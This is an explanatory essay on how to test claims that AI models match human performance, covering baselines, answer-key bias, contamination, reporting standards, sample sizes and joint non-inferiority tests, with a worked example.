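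Small handicaps in a test set-up can add up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an example in which nine features of the set-up, such as access to tools, each preserve 95% of a model's ability. If the effects are independent, the model shows only 63% of what it can do ($0.95^9$). Gringras and Salahshoor call independence a simplification, since one feature can make up for another. The same arithmetic applies to people who work quickly, without practice, on an unfamiliar website.

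Testers can't make every condition equal. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022) points out that a program can repeat a task many times without getting tired, and that people cannot set aside what they already know. Whether testers should try to remove such a difference depends on the claim. If the claim is about ability, people should have breaks, because fatigue hides what they know. If the claim is that a model checks documents as well as clerks do over a full shift, testers should not remove the clerks' fatigue, because that would make the clerks look better than they are at work.

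### A reason to try

Participants who earn the same amount for careful and careless answers may rush, which lowers the human baseline. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a fictional study with better incentives, in which experts earn $200 an hour and up to $200 more for a high score. Afterwards, 14 of the 15 experts rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Such ratings are weak evidence because few people admit to making little effort, so the time participants spent on each question is a useful check.

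The opposite mistake is to assume, without testing, that people would do well. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging a nonhuman's performance against an inflated idea of human competence. In the delegation experiments, people carried out 42% of the requests to cheat fully on die rolls, but someone who reads that a model helped with 5% of dishonest requests may imagine that people would have helped with none.

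### Independent marking

An answer key can reverse a comparison if its mistakes match one side's. Suppose the key to a 100-question test is wrong on 6 questions because its writers believed some popular myths. A person repeats all 6 myths, a model answers those 6 questions correctly, and each answers 84 of the other 94 correctly. Graded with this key, the person scores 90 and the model 84, although the model answered 90 questions correctly and the person 84.

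| | Answers that are true | Score according to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 84 | 90 |
| Model | 90 | 84 |

The model is 6 points better than the person but appears 6 points worse. If the model's developer had used an earlier version of the model to draft the answer key, the bias could favor the model instead.

STREAM's fictional test guards against this by having two experts who did not write the questions check the key, and by removing questions they disagree on. Graders should also not know which answers came from the model. Such blinding is harder when another model does the grading, because research that STREAM cites found that automated graders recognise and favour models from their own family. Strict marking rules can also fail correct answers, such as those given in different units.

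### Test items the model has already seen

If a model has memorised a share $m$ of the test items and answers a share $a$ of new items correctly, its score will be

$$m + (1-m)a$$

A model that gets 70% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a third of the test will score 80%. If people also score 80%, the result looks like parity, although the model would score 10 points below them on new questions.

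Researchers may themselves leak benchmark items into training data. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to the models within a year. A developer that trains on user conversations could then train its next model on those items.

The best protection is to write new questions, or use material published after the model's training data ends, as Meincke and colleagues did with newspaper dilemmas. Keeping a test private also helps, but outsiders then can't judge what it measures. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question, which reveals little of the test.

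### A task that represents the ability

A model can score well by using a clue unrelated to the ability being tested. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, a newsletter post, describes a system that identified skin cancer in photographs partly by looking for a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Matching dermatologists on those photographs would have been weak evidence of how well the system could diagnose a patient. Testers can check for such a shortcut by removing the clue, in this case the ruler, and seeing whether the score falls.

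A task without shortcuts can still be too narrow, as when testers use word limits to measure steerability in general, or an ethics questionnaire to predict how an agent will behave.

### What a report should include

Readers can check these conditions only if the testers describe what they did. STREAM has three items on human baselines, each with a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit.

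| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including experts' fields | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | How the testers motivated people, and how long a typical question took |

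Developers must include all of this in their own report on the model, even if someone else collected the human scores and published the details elsewhere. If there is no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another comparison. STREAM warns that comparing models only with each other can have a "ratcheting" effect, because the comparison models keep getting more capable. A model could look unremarkable next to the others even if all of them had passed the level that should cause concern.

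Another of STREAM's examples shows why both scores need an uncertainty measure. In its sample text, a fictional model scores 47.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%, and fictional experts score 62%, with an interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. If both scores come from the same test, the interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 26 points in the experts' favour. A reader who saw only that the two separate intervals overlap slightly might wrongly conclude that the model could be as good as the experts. Reports should therefore give an interval for the difference itself, which a non-inferiority test also requires.

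STREAM measures only how well a report describes a test. A developer could get full credit on the human-baseline items by disclosing a weak baseline, such as three students who spent ten minutes on the questions.

#### Three developers' reports

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report included a test that met the criterion in full or in part. No report met any of the other seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

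All three reports included a version of the virology test. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports gave human scores but no confidence intervals for the models, while the Gemini report gave confidence intervals but no human scores. No single report gave readers enough information to check a claim of parity on that test.

When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Gemini's results, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and "plausibly within the margin of error" on the others. The results on those other three tests do not by themselves establish parity.

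None of the reports stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions. Testers can specify this for a parity claim by publishing the equivalence margin before they see the scores.

The review covers only three reports, which Reed and colleagues chose partly for their unusual detail, and scoring them required some judgement. The models are also more than a year old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so newer ones may be better.

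#### Studies that use human judges

Parity claims based on preferences or ratings also depend on who judges the model's work. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 language-research papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people assessed long texts written by models. It checked whether each paper reported 20 details of its method, and counted a detail as reported if the paper gave any information about it.

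| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| What the judges assessed | 98% |
| Number of texts | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Instructions to judges | about 50% |
| Agreement between judges | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, although Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16. No paper used a power analysis, a calculation of how large a study must be to detect a difference of a given size.

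Such a calculation would often have shown that the sample was too small. The median sample was 170. If judges compared 170 pairs of texts and chose the model's text half the time, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7.5 points either way, even if all the judgements were independent. The study therefore could not show parity within 5 points, which would require about 385 pairs.

### Claims about several properties at once

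The claim that models match people in factuality, steerability and refusing unethical requests covers several measures, so a good result on one can hide a bad result on another. If a model scores 10 points above people on factuality, 5 points above on steerability and 15 points below on refusal, the average difference is zero, even though the model is much worse at refusing. Its higher factuality score does not reduce the harm to someone who receives a fraudulent message it helped write.

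The average also depends on how many benchmarks the tester chooses for each property. If the tester adds a second factuality benchmark on which the model is also 10 points ahead, the average rises to +2.5.

A joint claim therefore needs parity on each property separately. Refusal needs two measures, harmful compliance and over-refusal, which makes four in all. Let $D_i$ be the true difference on measure $i$, with positive values in the model's favour, and let $\delta_i$ be the margin for that measure. The tester has to reject the first of these hypotheses in favour of the second:

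$$H_0: D_i \le -\delta_i \text{ for at least one } i \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: D_i > -\delta_i \text{ for every } i$$

The model must pass all four non-inferiority tests. If each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a model that falls short, the chance of a false joint claim is also at most 5%, so the individual tests don't need to be stricter. But a joint claim is harder to establish. If a model that should pass has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 41% chance of passing all four ($0.8^4$). Raising that to 80% requires about a 95% chance of passing each test, and therefore larger samples.

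Testers who run all four tests and announce only the successes are more likely to claim parity falsely. A model that falls just short on all four could have up to a 19% chance of passing at least one by luck ($1 - 0.95^4$).

#### The same version and settings

All four results must come from the same model with the same settings. The table shows how a developer could make a misleading claim by combining results from two ways of running one model.

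| Settings | Factuality | Steerability | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search on, strict safety filter | Matches people | Falls short | Matches people | Falls short |
| Web search off, light safety filter | Falls short | Matches people | Falls short | Matches people |

No single setting makes the model match people on all four measures. A careless summary could still claim that it does, because the model matches people on each measure under at least one setting.

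Safety tests make it quite likely that a parity claim will mix results from a model with and without its safeguards. STREAM asks developers to say whether the safeguards were on, and ideally to test the model both ways. Removing the safeguards helps reveal dangerous knowledge, but the relevant result for a claim about refusal is the one with the safeguards that users will encounter.

Many published studies leave these details out. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic evaluations of language models from 2022 to early 2026. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, reported whether reasoning was on. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Readers may then wrongly conclude that current models fall short of people because an old, cheap one failed, or that the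 free version matches people because the best model succeeded.

The reference group should also be the same for every measure, or the claim should name the group used for each. A model that matches crowdworkers on factuality and lawyers on refusals has not matched any one group on both.

### The objection that people and AI work together

Some researchers think comparing models with unaided people is the wrong goal. *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that if benchmarks reward beating a person who works alone, developers will tend to build replacements for people, which could lower wages and increase inequality. Developers will also have less reason to build models that ask useful questions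 or admit uncertainty.

A parity score is also a poor guide to how useful a model is as a partner. Suppose a person and two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, so both models are at parity with the person. The first model misses the same 20 questions as the person, and the second misses 20 different ones. If the person could always tell which of two answers was right, working with the first model would leave the score at 80, while working with the second would raise it to 100.

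The performance of real human-AI teams is hard to predict. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study in which people and AI together appraised evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone. They also cite research finding that a more accurate model could make a team less effective, because people had more trouble predicting when the model would be wrong.

These are good reasons to test teams more often, but they don't remove the need for parity tests. A publisher deciding whether a model can check facts overnight, with no editor on duty, needs to know how well the model does alone. If an editor will review every correction, the team's accuracy matters more. Kulveit and colleagues accept that standalone tests measure something different, and they don't want to abandon them. The first experiment they propose would compare four ways of fixing real software faults: a developer alone,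 an AI alone, and two forms of collaboration. Comparing the first two is a parity test, and the other two would show whether an employer would do better to keep both the developer and the AI.

A parity claim should compare the model with the people who would otherwise do the work. If a company's staff already use AI, matching their performance without it doesn't show that the model matches them as they now work. Testers should report whether they allowed participants to use AI and, if not, how they enforced the ban. If crowdworkers secretly paste the questions into a chatbot, the human baseline will partly measure the chatbot's performance.

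### A claim that evidence could support

Suppose a tester compares a model with 400 administrative assistants and obtains these invented results, with margins fixed in advance.

| Measure | Model | People | Difference in points (95% interval) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 88% | 87% | +1 (−1 to +3) | 3 |
| Edits made as instructed, with nothing else changed | 91% | 87% | +4 (+1 to +7) | 5 |
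| Harmful requests declined | 94% | 94% | 0 (−2 to +2) | 3 |
| Acceptable requests carried out | 95% | 96% | −1 (−3 to +1) | 5 |

The lower end of every interval is above the negative of its margin, so the model passes all four tests. If the comparison also met the six conditions, the tester could publish the table with this sentence:

> In September 2026, version 2.1 of Model X, with web search and its standard safeguards on, did at least as well as 400 American administrative assistants, within the margins shown, on new office tasks. The tasks tested factual accuracy, editing to instructions, declining harmful requests and carrying out acceptable ones. The model and the assistants had the same instructions, time and search engine, and the assistants earned a bonus for accuracy. Independent graders marked the work without knowing whose it was.
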